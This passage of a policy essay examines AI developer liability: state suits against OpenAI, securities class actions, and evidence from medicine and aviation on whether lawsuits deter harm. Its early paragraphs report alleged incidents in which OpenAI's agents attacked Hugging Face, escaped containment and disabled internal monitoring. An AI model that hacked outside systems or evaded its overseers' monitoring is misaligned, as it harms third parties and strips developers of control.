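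The eight states that sued on 14 October are Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Each filed in its own courts, but Bernard and Hendrix report that the states share counsel and that their complaints contain long identical passages. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general. The group is much smaller than the 42 attorneys general who sued Meta in 2023, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

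Most of the allegations resemble those against Meta. The states say OpenAI promised a safe product while ChatGPT encouraged suicide, violence and delusions, and that it collected children's data without proper consent. They also accuse the company of breaking a pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research, and of rushing out models without enough testing. OpenAI replied that it has industry-leading protections for young users and that AI policies should apply to the whole industry.

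The passages on "rogue" agents concern computer crimes and deception that users never intended, and they rely on OpenAI's statements about the Hugging Face hack. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, added the separate count on testing autonomous agents. She had already led 15 states in demanding answers from OpenAI in August, according to her office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026).

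California filed a suit entirely about this kind of risk on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it. It also alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards while experimenting with its models, and that it had missed or ignored earlier signs that agents were escaping.

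California calls this a public nuisance and wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singled the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to its technical reports and stronger safeguards (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

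The state suits are more relevant to frontier risk than the private ones because a state doesn't have to find an injured client. It can seek penalties for the conduct itself, even after a near miss, and ask a judge to stop that conduct before anyone gets hurt. It can also challenge what a developer does with unreleased models.

Penalties for near misses could change a developer's decisions considerably. In the worm example, containment costs $600,000 a year and saves the developer only $200,000 in settlements. If nine harmless escapes happen for every damaging one, the chance of any escape is 20% a year, and better containment halves it. If a state collected $4 million for every escape, harmless or not, containment would save the developer another $400,000 a year and would just pay for itself. A court would have to find 400 violations in each escape to reach that amount at $10,000 per violation.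 The state would also have to learn of every escape, including those that only the developer had noticed.

Courts may decide that testing a dangerous model is not a public nuisance, in which case California's theory would fail. Developers can avoid the deception claims by making fewer promises about safety. Even California's case relies partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, including an October report that agents inside the company had been able to disable its monitoring. Other developers may decide it is safer not to publish such reports.

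## What securities class actions pay, and who bears the cost

Investors can sue an AI company over a false safety claim even if its models have hurt nobody. In a securities class action, people who bought a company's shares allege that it misled them and that they lost money when the truth came out. Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, all have public shareholders. Anthropic joined them in November by offering 980 million shares at $83 each, about $81 billion in total (Anthropic, 2026).

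### From a false statement to a settlement

Suppose an AI company tells investors that it tests every new model for dangerous abilities before release. A newspaper then reports that the company skipped the tests on its last two models, and the share price falls from $100 to $90. Someone who bought at $100 has lost $10 a share and can sue under Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud. The investor must show that the statement was false or misleading on a point that mattered to investors, that the company knew this or was reckless about it, and that the falsehood caused the loss. Investors don't have to prove that they read the statement, because courts have presumed since *Basic v. Levinson* in 1988 that the price of a widely traded share reflects the company's public statements. Everyone who bought at the inflated price can therefore join one class.

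Until 1995 the first lawyer to file often ran the case, with a client who owned only a few shares. Congress tried to change this with the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act. Judges now presume that the investor with the largest financial interest should be the lead plaintiff, and the lead plaintiff picks the lawyers. The rule favours pension funds and other institutions, which lose enough to have a reason to supervise the lawyers. Institutions led or co-led 61% of the fraud cases that settled in the first half of 2026, according to Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Settlements* (2026).

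The act also made suits harder to start. The complaint must set out facts that strongly suggest the company knew the truth or was reckless, and the lawyers usually get no discovery until the judge has ruled on a motion to dismiss. Until then, they have to rely on former employees, news reports and government investigations. If nobody outside the AI company had learned about the skipped tests, the share price would not have fallen and there would be no case.

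Most suits end without a payment. The D&O Diary's *NERA securities class action lawsuit filings declined in 2025* (2026) gives ten years of figures from NERA, an economic consulting firm. Defendants moved to dismiss 96% of cases. Of every 100 cases with such a motion, plaintiffs dropped 21 and judges ruled on the motion in 73, dismissing about 45 and letting about 28 continue at least in part.

Cases that are not dismissed nearly always settle. One reason is the directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance that companies buy to cover their managers and usually themselves. These policies typically exclude deliberate fraud, but only once a court has made a final ruling that it happened. A trial could therefore leave the managers without cover and the plaintiffs with less money to collect, whereas the insurers still pay if the case settles.

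### One settlement, followed through

Cornerstone, another consulting firm, counts cases slightly differently from NERA. In this table the dismissals are NERA's and the other figures are Cornerstone's.

| | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New suits | 207 | 121 |
| Dismissals | 155 | 56 |
| Settlements | 74 | 39 |
| Total paid | $3.0bn | $2.2bn |
| Median settlement | $17.3m | $20.0m |
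| Median share of estimated losses | 6.5% | 5.4% |

The median case now takes 3.7 years to settle, according to NERA data cited in Cooley's *Securities class action trends* (2026). NERA's *Recent Trends in Securities Class Action Litigation*, by Flores, Starykh and Velikova, reports that plaintiffs' lawyers received $797 million in fees and expenses in 2025, about 27% of what defendants paid.

Nobody publishes a current figure for the insurers' share. John Coffee's *Reforming the Securities Class Action* (2006) cited data in which insurers paid about two thirds of the cost, companies paid nearly all the rest and individual officers paid less than 1%. Applying those older proportions to the median 2025 settlement roughly shows who pays and who receives the money.

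| | |
|---|---|
| Investors' estimated losses | $266m |
| Settlement (6.5% of losses) | $17.3m |
| Insurers pay | $11.5m |
| The company pays | $5.8m |
| Plaintiffs' lawyers receive | $4.7m |
| Shareholders receive | $12.6m |
| A shareholder who lost $10,000 receives | $474 |

The last line assumes that every eligible shareholder files a claim. If shareholders file claims for only half of the losses, the payment doubles to about $950. Smaller settlements usually carry a higher fee percentage than the average used here, which would leave shareholders with a little less.

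The share of harm paid, r, could be higher or lower than 6.5%. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Settlements* warns that its loss estimates follow the methods plaintiffs use and do not measure what shareholders really lost. If the true loss were half the estimate, the settlement would cover 13% of it. But the 6.5% also leaves out all the suits that judges dismissed, and counting any that deserved to succeed would lower r.

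### Shareholders who pay themselves

Coffee's main objection to these suits is that they are circular. A company's money belongs to its shareholders, so when the company pays a settlement, its shareholders are paying other shareholders and often themselves.

A pension fund that owns a tenth of the company in the table and suffered a tenth of the losses would receive $1.26 million from the settlement. As a part owner, it would bear $580,000 of the company's payment, plus another $1.15 million if the insurers recover their money through higher premiums. In that case, the fund would end up about $470,000 worse off, which is its share of the plaintiffs' lawyers' bill. It would also bear part of the cost of the company's own lawyers.

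A saver who bought the shares years before the false statement gets nothing from the settlement but still bears part of its cost as an owner. Someone who sold at the inflated price keeps the profit. Coffee concluded that only deterrence, not compensation, could justify the suits, but the managers who decide what to tell investors pay almost nothing. *Outside Director Liability* (Black, Cheffins and Klausner, 2006) found 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors (board members who are not company managers) had paid damages or settlements with their own money.

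This objection is about who pays and whether they can influence the company's conduct, so it stands even if Gilles and Friedman are right that it hardly matters who receives the money. A pension fund with a tenth of the shares could demand a new chief executive, but a saver with ten shares could not.

Managers can still suffer in other ways. *The Consequences to Managers for Financial Misrepresentation* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) tracked 2,206 people whom the US government held responsible for misleading investors, and found that 93% had lost their jobs by the end of the government's case. These cases were serious enough to attract the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or prosecutors, so the job losses can't be attributed to private suits, and managers in a typical class action probably fare better.

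Law professor Jill Fisch gives a different reply in *Confronting the Circularity Problem in Private Securities Litigation* (2009). Investors who research companies before trading help keep prices accurate, and fraud hurts them more than people who hold index funds. Compensating them protects work that benefits the whole market. This is a better argument for paying professional investors than for paying everyone who bought during the fraud.

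The circularity objection is weakest when the company itself sold the overpriced shares, as in a suit over a public offering. A newly public developer has most reason to fear this kind of suit. Anthropic sold about 956 million of the 980 million shares in its offering, for roughly $79 billion. If it had misled the buyers, a settlement would return some of that money. If those buyers owned a tenth of the company, they would bear a tenth of the settlement's cost, and its founders, staff and earlier investors would bear the rest.

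### Whether the merits matter, and whether insurers are watching

*Do the Merits Matter?* (1991), by the Stanford law professor Janet Cooper Alexander, examined suits against computer companies that went public in early 1983, shortly before share prices in the industry fell. The cases tended to settle for about a quarter of the potential damages, and the strength of a case apparently made little difference. If every company whose share price fell had to pay the same percentage of the loss, an honest company would gain nothing in court from its honesty. Alexander attributed the pattern to insurance and the risks of a trial, which gave the managers and both sides' lawyers reasons to avoid a verdict.

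Her sample was very small, and she wrote before the 1995 act. Johnson, Nelson and Pritchard's *Do the Merits Matter More?* (2007) compared suits against technology companies from before and after the act. It found that signs of fraud, such as a company having to correct its accounts, became better predictors of who was sued and how the case ended. But Stephen Choi's *Do the Merits Matter Less After the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act?* (2007) found that the act discouraged some suits because their evidence was not already public, even though they might previously have succeeded. Suits over a hidden safety failure would face the same problem.

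Cornerstone's recent statistics suggest that the merits of a case have some influence on the size of its settlement. The size of investors' losses is the best predictor, but accounting irregularities and related criminal charges also raise the amount. Together with other factors, such as the company's assets, these explain about 75% of the variation between settlements. Some of the factors, including assets, have little to do with fault, so a rich company tends to pay more than a poor one for the same lie.

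Insurers could make up for some of this by charging careless companies more, or by refusing to cover them until they improved. For *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* (2007), Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed underwriters, brokers and others in the D&O market. Underwriters said they considered a company's culture and its managers' character when setting a price. But Baker and Griffith reported that insurers did almost nothing to monitor a company or help it avoid trouble after selling it a policy.

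This is partly another agency problem, because managers choose the insurance and don't want an insurer telling them how to run the company. An insurer that insisted on changes would lose the business to a competitor. Price differences alone may be too small to influence managers. A company with $10 billion in profits will not reorganise its safety testing to reduce a premium from $3 million to $2 million.

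Insurance matters less for the biggest companies, because few can buy more than several hundred million dollars of coverage. If a frontier developer settled for $2 billion, it would pay most of the money itself.

### Evidence that the suits deter

Companies that get sued differ from those that don't, so researchers can learn little about deterrence by comparing the two groups. They have instead studied legal changes that made suits harder in some places but not in others.

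In July 1999, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled in *In re Silicon Graphics* that investors must allege facts pointing to deliberate recklessness, a stricter test than other appeals courts used. In *Do Securities Class Actions Deter Misreporting?* (2018), Justin Hopkins tested whether companies in those states then misreported more, by comparing the change there with the change in other states. If misreporting had risen from 4% to 7% of companies in the west and from 4% to 5% elsewhere, for example, the estimated effect of the ruling would be two percentage points. Hopkins found that misreporting did rise more in the Ninth Circuit, which suggests that the threat of a suit had been deterring it.

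However, the Ninth Circuit includes Silicon Valley, and technology shares crashed less than a year after the ruling, so companies there may have had unusual reasons to make their accounts look better. Comparing them with technology companies in other states reduces this problem, but Silicon Valley may still have been different.

Other studies concern derivative suits, in which shareholders sue directors on the company's behalf and any money recovered goes to the company. Between 1989 and 2005, 23 states passed universal demand laws, which require shareholders to ask the board to act before they sue. Boards rarely agree to sue their own members. Because states passed these laws in different years, researchers could compare companies in states that had just passed one with companies elsewhere.

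Ian Appel's *Governance by Litigation* found that companies covered by the laws adopted more rules protecting managers from shareholders. *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure* (2018), by Bourveau, Lou and Wang, found that these companies also told investors more, issuing more earnings forecasts and writing longer discussions of their results. The second finding is worrying for AI safety because it suggests that the threat of a suit can make companies disclose less.

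But the laws may not have had the effect on lawsuits that these studies assume. *The Need to Validate Exogenous Shocks* (Donelson et al., 2022) found no convincing evidence that the laws had reduced derivative suits. If that is right, something else probably explains the changes in governance and disclosure. The Ninth Circuit result is therefore the better evidence for deterrence, but it concerns accounting, which is much easier to check than a claim about a model's safety.

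Lawsuits are also a small part of what a company loses when its dishonesty comes out. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) studied 585 companies that the SEC had pursued for misleading investors. Their legal penalties, including class action settlements, averaged $23.5 million. Their share prices fell by far more than the penalties and the correction of their accounts could explain. The paper estimated the damage to their reputations at over 7.5 times the legal penalties.

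Lawsuits may still be needed when a company harms people other than its investors and customers. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly found no comparable loss of reputation when companies broke environmental laws, in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005). Investors and customers punish a company that cheats them, but seem much less concerned about one that pollutes someone else's river. The owners of machines damaged by an escaped computer worm would be in the same position as the people living by the river.

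### Suits over AI

Investors are already suing over AI. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026) counted 15 AI-related suits in the first half of 2026, nearly as many as in all of 2025. They made up 13% of the main group of filings but 73% of the investor losses at stake, and two suits accounted for most of those losses. Four law firms brought 12 of the 15 suits. Law360 (2026) reported that the SEC was meanwhile doing less enforcement, which leaves more of it to private lawyers.

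No investors are known to have filed a securities class action over a frontier developer's claims about the dangers of its models. The nearest precedents involve self-driving vehicles. Investors accused the trucking company TuSimple of exaggerating its commitment to safety and rushing its tests to beat competitors. The company agreed to pay $189 million in 2024, but it had already closed its American trucking business, so the payment could not make its trucks safer. That year, a federal judge in California dismissed a suit against Tesla over its claims about its Autopilot system.

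A derivative suit filed against Alphabet's board in November 2026 comes closer to targeting a frontier developer. Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* describes allegations that the company misled the public and unlawfully trained its models on creative works, images and voiceprints. The complaint is about copying and privacy, but shareholders can also bring derivative suits over physical danger. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, Boeing's directors settled a derivative suit for $237.5 million. Insurers paid the money to Boeing, which also agreed to appoint a director with safety expertise and an ombudsman for employees who raise concerns.

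### Safer conduct or vaguer promises

The rules are stricter for a company that has just gone public. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors don't have to prove that the company knew a statement in its offering documents was false. Suppose Anthropic's documents contained an important false statement about safety, and its shares fell 20%, to $66.40, when the truth came out. The people who bought in the offering would have lost about $16 billion. Cases brought only under the 1933 act settled for a median of 12.9% of estimated losses in 2025. At that rate, Anthropic would pay $2.1 billion. But very large cases usually settle for a smaller percentage. At the 3% typical of fraud cases with losses above $1 billion, it would pay about $490 million.

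Investor suits can also cover near misses, which tort law cannot. For example, a developer worth $1 trillion might tell investors that its test systems are sealed off from the internet, and a worm might then escape without harming anyone. If the shares fell by 5%, or $50 billion, and half of that loss fell on people who bought after the false statement, a settlement at 3% of their losses would cost $750 million. About a third of the suits that ended in 2025 settled, so the expected cost is about $250 million per escape. Better containment that cut the chance of an escape from 2% to 1% a year would save the developer an expected $2.5 million a year, four times what the containment costs in the worm example.

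The 3% may be too high for losses that large, since the largest settlement of any kind in the first half of 2026 was $740 million. At 0.5%, containment would save about $420,000 a year, which would no longer cover its cost.

A developer can also avoid the suit much more cheaply by never saying that its test systems are sealed off. Courts treat a phrase like "we take safety seriously" as too vague for investors to rely on. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements. A developer that stops making specific claims saves nearly as much as one that fixes its containment, without spending the $600,000.

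A company can also warn investors about a wide range of risks. The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 for Meta's, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. It includes a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). An investor who has read that will find it hard to argue that the company hid the danger. But the warning doesn't help people who never bought the shares. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else and proposes a second prospectus to cover them.

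A long filing can also lack candour. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic played down the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in order to sound like a normal business. Securities law gives it little reason to do otherwise. The law requires a company to be honest with investors about what it will do, and a developer could comply by announcing that it will put profit first.

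Vague wording does not always protect a company, though. The Ninth Circuit has held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. It applied this rule to Alphabet in 2021, over a security flaw that had exposed users' data, and to Facebook in 2023, over Cambridge Analytica's misuse of data. A developer whose agents had already broken into other companies' systems would risk liability if it told investors only that such break-ins might happen. The rule gives developers a reason to disclose serious incidents they might prefer to keep quiet.

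Laws that require developers to publish safety plans also make it harder for them to stay silent. When California's SB 53 requires a company to describe how it tests its models, investors can compare that description with what the company does. But the company can still write a plan that promises very little. Securities suits therefore improve safety most when someone else, such as a legislature or a large customer, insists on a specific promise, and otherwise they mainly reward careful wording.

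### Taking away the class action

A company can also try to stop its shareholders from suing together. In September 2025 the SEC announced that it would no longer object to companies going public with rules that send investors' claims to arbitration. Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX becomes the first major IPO issuer* (2026) reports that SpaceX was the first large company to do so. Its rules also ban class actions and jury trials.

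SpaceX requires shareholders to bring their claims in the Texas Business Court. But only federal courts can hear claims under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, including Rule 10b-5 fraud claims, so those claims go to arbitration instead, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions*. Only investors with at least 3% of the shares can bring a derivative suit, a stake worth about $52.5 billion at the $1.75 trillion valuation used in Traders Union's *SpaceX IPO governance structure raises shareholder accountability risks*.

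These rules may not survive. Both securities acts forbid agreements that waive investors' rights under them, and DLA Piper (2025) expects investors to use those provisions to challenge mandatory arbitration. Morgan Lewis' *SEC Issues Policy Statement Permitting Arbitration Clauses in Registration Statements* (2025) questions whether companies incorporated in Delaware, such as Anthropic, could use an arbitration clause.

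If the rules hold, a fund that lost $50 million could still afford to arbitrate alone, but a saver who lost $2,000 would need a law firm to sign up thousands of others and file all their claims at once. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* think SpaceX could face an impractical number of arbitrations that way. A company that has to pay separate arbitration fees for thousands of small claims may prefer a class action.

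## Whether liability has made other industries safer

Lawsuits over AI are too recent for anyone to have measured their effect on injuries. Medicine, manufacturing and aviation have a much longer history of lawsuits. Lawmakers have repeatedly made it easier or harder to sue in these fields, often in some places and not others, so researchers can compare injuries where the law changed with injuries where it didn't.

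### Hospitals after damage caps

Many American states limit what a malpractice victim can receive for pain and suffering. Under a $250,000 cap, a patient with $100,000 in medical bills and a $1 million award for pain would get $350,000 instead of $1.1 million. A cap therefore lowers r, the share of the harm that the defendant pays for. If the threat of a suit makes hospitals more careful, injuries should rise after a state adopts a cap.

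Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, found that some injuries rose after states capped malpractice damages. They compared five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005 with 26 states that did not, and counted preventable events such as infections and surgical objects left inside patients. In a working paper that Nora Freeman Engstrom reviewed for Jotwell in 2015, a broad range of these injuries rose by 10% to 15%. Deaths did not noticeably increase.

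The rise was gradual and included bloodstream infections, which seldom lead to lawsuits. Black told Relias Media that people are less careful when they are less liable, and that hospitals may also invest less in safety. But he said doctors might also have become more willing to attempt risky procedures, which would raise the injury count even if they worked as carefully as before. The counts come from hospital billing records, which miss many injuries. Because only five states adopted caps, some other change in health care could also explain the result.

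It is surprising that caps had any effect, because r is close to zero for an individual doctor. Most negligently injured patients (98%) never sue. Engstrom notes that one in six people with a good claim gets nothing, and that a doctor's insurance premium usually doesn't depend on the doctor's own record. But doctors may respond to things that insurance doesn't cover, such as the time and distress of being sued, and hospitals may have more money at stake than doctors do. If so, r understates the pressure a lawsuit puts on people.

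Other studies of patient safety have found less evidence of deterrence. The Harvard Medical Practice Study, which examined New York hospitals in 1984, estimated that malpractice suits cut negligent injuries by 29%. However, Hyman and Silver (2005), in *The Poor State of Health Care Quality*, acknowledge that the result was not statistically significant. The study also had no change in the law to examine, and because careless hospitals attract more suits, its estimate could have missed part of any deterrent effect.

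Frakes and Jena (2014), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, used national hospital records from 1979 to 2005 and concluded that liability had at most a modest effect on quality. They suggested this was because courts usually judge doctors by what other doctors do. A doctor who follows a mediocre custom is fairly safe from a suit, so raising or lowering damages changes little.

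### More tests without healthier patients

Liability can also make doctors do things that protect them rather than their patients. This is called defensive medicine, a form of defensive spending. Health insurance pays for most tests, so an extra scan costs the doctor almost nothing and may help in court.

Kessler and McClellan (1996), in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, studied elderly Medicare patients with serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990. They compared trends in states that had directly limited malpractice liability, for example by capping damages, with those in states that hadn't. The limits reduced medical spending by 5% to 9% without a substantial effect on deaths or complications. Kessler (1999), in *The Effects of Liability Rules on Medical Practice*, estimated that the extra treatment patients received without such limits cost more than $500,000 for each additional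 patient who survived a year.

This result has not held up well. A later re-analysis, summarised in Cato Institute's *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine Revisited*, found a similar drop in spending with similar controls, but almost no drop with more controls. The same research found that in nine states that adopted caps in the 2000s, hospital spending did not change significantly, while Medicare's spending on doctors' services rose by 4% to 5%. One possible reason for the rise is that doctors who feared lawsuits had been avoiding risky patients and procedures.

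The US military offers a cleaner test. Active-duty service members cannot sue over treatment by military doctors on a base, but their families can, as can service members treated at civilian hospitals. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber 2019) compared the care service members received on and off base, then subtracted the same difference for patients who could sue in either place. For example, if care on base cost 8% less for service members and 3% less for other patients, the estimated effect of immunity would be a reduction of about 5% in the cost of care.

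Frakes and Gruber's actual estimate was also 5%. According to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), patients who couldn't sue received 22% less diagnostic testing, with no evidence that their health was worse. Fifteen military hospitals closed during the study, which pushed some service members into civilian hospitals, where they could sue. In the online appendix, Frakes and Gruber report that treatment of service members living near a closed hospital then became 3% to 4% more intensive, relative to other patients there.

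These patients were unusually healthy, and their doctors were more likely than most to be salaried. Fewer than 1% of the patients died within a year, and only 1.5% had a recorded safety incident, so a small deterioration would have been hard to detect.

Removing the right to sue did no measurable harm, even though merely capping damages did. One possible explanation is that Zabinski and Black compared whole hospitals, while Frakes and Gruber compared patients who often shared a hospital. If a military hospital neglected infection control because many of its patients couldn't sue, service members and their families would both get more infections, and comparing the two groups would not reveal the problem. Liability could therefore improve hospital-wide precautions even if the extra scans it encourages for individual patients do little good.

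### Anaesthesia

Anaesthesia became much safer in the 1980s, and Hyman and Silver attribute much of the improvement to lawsuits. Early in the decade, American anaesthetists in many areas paid two or three times the average malpractice premium. In April 1982 the television network ABC broadcast a programme warning that thousands of patients would die or suffer brain damage under anaesthesia. The American Society of Anesthesiologists started a safety campaign the next year. It studied past malpractice claims, set monitoring standards and had machines fitted with safety devices.

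By the usual account, anaesthesia deaths fell from one in every 10,000 to 20,000 operations to one in 200,000 within about a decade. One insurer cut premiums for anaesthetists at Harvard's hospitals by a third in one year. Ellison Pierce, who led the safety campaign, said malpractice claims and bad publicity had forced the profession to act. He and his colleagues had long known that many of the deaths were preventable.

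The improvement in anaesthesia safety may be exaggerated. In *Anesthesia safety*, Lagasse (2002) reviewed earlier studies and added data from two hospital networks for 1992 to 1999. Errors by anaesthesia staff had contributed to 14 deaths in about 184,000 operations, or one in 13,000. Lagasse thought the figure of one in 200,000 might come from a study that counted only healthier patients whose deaths were due entirely to the anaesthetic. But anaesthetists now treat frailer patients, so an unchanged death rate could still mean safer care.

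Even if deaths did fall twentyfold, nobody knows how much of the fall was due to liability. Every American anaesthetist faced the television programme, the new monitors and the high premiums at about the same time, so there is no comparison group. Pierce's testimony is good evidence that lawsuits helped to start the campaign. It also helped that anaesthetists could buy equipment that worked, and that insurers in some states gave discounts to those who followed the new standards.

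### Manufacturers and their suppliers

Manufacturers can respond to liability by designing a safer product or by not making the product. The economists Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore looked for both effects in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993) by comparing manufacturers in industries with different liability costs. At the average cost in their sample, liability increased spending on product research, relative to sales, by about 15%. At very high costs, it reduced research. Fitzpatrick (2022), in *Do Class Actions Deter Wrongdoing?*, counts their work as evidence for deterrence, while noting the reversal at high costs. But research spending is only a proxy for safety, and industries with high liability costs may differ in other ways that affect how much research they do.

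High liability costs can drive suppliers out of a market, as happened with medical implants. Around 1990 a small company called Vitek went bankrupt after its jaw implants failed, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the Teflon in them. Suits over silicone breast implants also alarmed suppliers. DuPont won most of its cases, but it spent tens of millions of dollars defending a material worth a few cents per implant. DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped selling materials to companies that made permanent implants.

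In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo measured the effects of lawsuits against companies that supplied plastics for medical implants. Patents on implants fell by about 36% relative to patents on other medical devices. Patents on the plastics themselves did not fall significantly, since the suppliers had many other customers. Congress protected the suppliers from most of these suits in 1998. Patent counts can't show whether patients were better or worse off, because some of the implants that were never developed might have been dangerous.

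A supplier that makes $50,000 a year from implant companies and expects to spend $1 million a year on lawyers as a result will stop selling to them, even if it expects to win every case. An AI developer whose model is a small part of someone else's medical product could make the same calculation.

Galasso and Luo found a different effect in *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017). Laws that limited the liability of doctors and hospitals were followed by fewer patents on medical devices, probably because doctors who worry about lawsuits are more eager to buy safer equipment. Liability for businesses that use AI could likewise create demand for safer models, even if nobody sued the developer.

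Critics of product liability often cite light aircraft. American manufacturers shipped almost 18,000 small planes in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994, and blamed much of the fall on lawsuits. In 1994 Congress barred most suits against manufacturers over small planes more than 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), by Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok, compared these planes with newer ones, which the law didn't cover. The older planes became about 14% less likely to have an accident. Their owners and pilots could no longer expect money from the manufacturer after a crash, and they flew less at night, wore seat belts more often and filed more flight plans.

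This is good evidence that liability can make users less careful, but it doesn't show that liability failed to make planes safer. Manufacturers couldn't redesign planes that had left the factory 18 years earlier, and they remained liable for new ones. Pilots also have far more control over a crash than a bystander has over an escaped computer worm.

### The dispute over product liability

In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued that liability for widely sold products may do more harm than good. They reasoned that customers avoid products with a bad reputation, regulators ban some dangers outright, and many injured people already have insurance. Liability can only add to these protections, and its legal costs are high. They also found no convincing statistical evidence that product liability had reduced accidents.

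Suppose a product would injure 100 people a year, at $1 million each, if its maker took no precautions. Pressure from customers and regulators leads the maker to prevent 80 of the injuries, and liability leads it to prevent another five, which saves $5 million before the cost of the precautions. The other 15 victims collect $15 million, and the legal system spends another $15 million delivering that compensation, three times what liability saves. If customers and regulators had no effect and liability prevented 60 injuries, it would save $60 million at a legal cost of $40 million.

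In *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010), John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied that Polinsky and Shavell had drawn a sweeping conclusion from a handful of studies and put too much faith in markets and regulators. They also objected to treating lawsuits only as a way to reduce accidents. In their view, someone hurt by a defective product has a right to hold the manufacturer to account, and health insurance does not provide that.

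The objection about evidence is fair, since failing to detect an effect in a few industries doesn't show there is none. The point about rights is separate, and would stand even if lawsuits prevented nothing. But Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning supports AI liability more than their conclusion suggests, because they accepted that the case for liability is stronger where market pressure and regulation are weak. A customer who likes a chatbot has little reason to stop paying for it because it helped someone else plan a shooting, so market pressure against that kind of harm is weak.

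Fitzpatrick draws a much more favourable conclusion from the research. He argues that companies respond to costs, that most studies find some deterrence, and that critics should have to show otherwise. Besides medicine, his examples include workers' compensation, where workplace deaths fell after benefits for injured employees rose, and laws that made bars liable for drunk customers, after which alcohol-related road deaths fell. An endowment from the trial lawyers' association supported the paper, though Fitzpatrick does cite studies with contrary results.

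Some of those exceptions matter more than Fitzpatrick's summary suggests. He lists traffic accidents as support, but one of the studies he relies on found that several kinds of limits on lawsuits reduced accident deaths. Engstrom describes similarly mixed findings on no-fault car insurance, which restricts suits between drivers. Some researchers found that road deaths rose markedly after New Zealand and Quebec adopted it, while others found no effect in American states. Fitzpatrick also cites an experiment in which the threat of criminal punishment changed what people said they would do, but the threat of a tort suit did not. These studies measure such different things that counting those for and against can't settle whether liability improves safety.

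Dean Ball, who writes about technology policy, accepts that AI developers may have to bear some liability but fears that too much would stifle software. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he writes that, for catastrophes, empirical evidence suggests "liability alone only weakly incentivizes companies to mitigate against these tail risks". He thinks managers put such extreme costs out of their minds instead of spending money to prevent them.

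None of the medical studies tests this claim, because they concern everyday injuries. Another study by Viscusi, from 1998, may be the most relevant. It compared states that allow punitive damages with the few that don't and, according to Fitzpatrick's notes, found no difference in chemical accidents, chemical releases or accident deaths. That fits Ball's view only loosely. Chemical companies operate in many states and answer to federal regulators, so one state's law may have little effect on how they run a plant. The study also tested whether punitive damages added anything to ordinary liability, not whether ordinary liability worked.

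The implant study gives more support to Ball's worry about innovation. However, Viscusi and Moore found that liability harmed innovation only when its costs were very high, and payments over AI injuries have so far been small compared with the leading developers' resources. A start-up could reach the harmful range much sooner than Google.

### Which results could apply to AI

The hospital studies are a reasonable guide to liability's effect on chatbot injuries, but a poor guide to its effect on rare, very large harms. How well a result from another industry applies to AI depends on several features of that industry.

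**Known precautions.** Anaesthetists could buy a monitor that warned them when a patient was short of oxygen. Chatbot developers can also try specific precautions, such as checking users' ages, ending dangerous conversations or sending them to a human reviewer, and can test whether these work. Some precautions against larger harms are equally concrete, including the better containment in the worm example. But nobody knows how to make sure that a highly capable model will never act against its developer's wishes. A developer worried about liability for that could still delay the model or limit what it can do.

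For liability to deter companies, they must also be able to predict the lawsuit. Fitzpatrick describes a survey in which the top lawyers at America's 500 largest companies rated how well they had been able to predict the class actions they faced. They reported a moderate or high ability more than 90% of the time for some types of suit, but only 25% of the time for suits based on a new legal theory. After two years of chatbot cases, a developer is unlikely to be surprised by another one, but a suit over an escaped agent would still involve mostly untested law.

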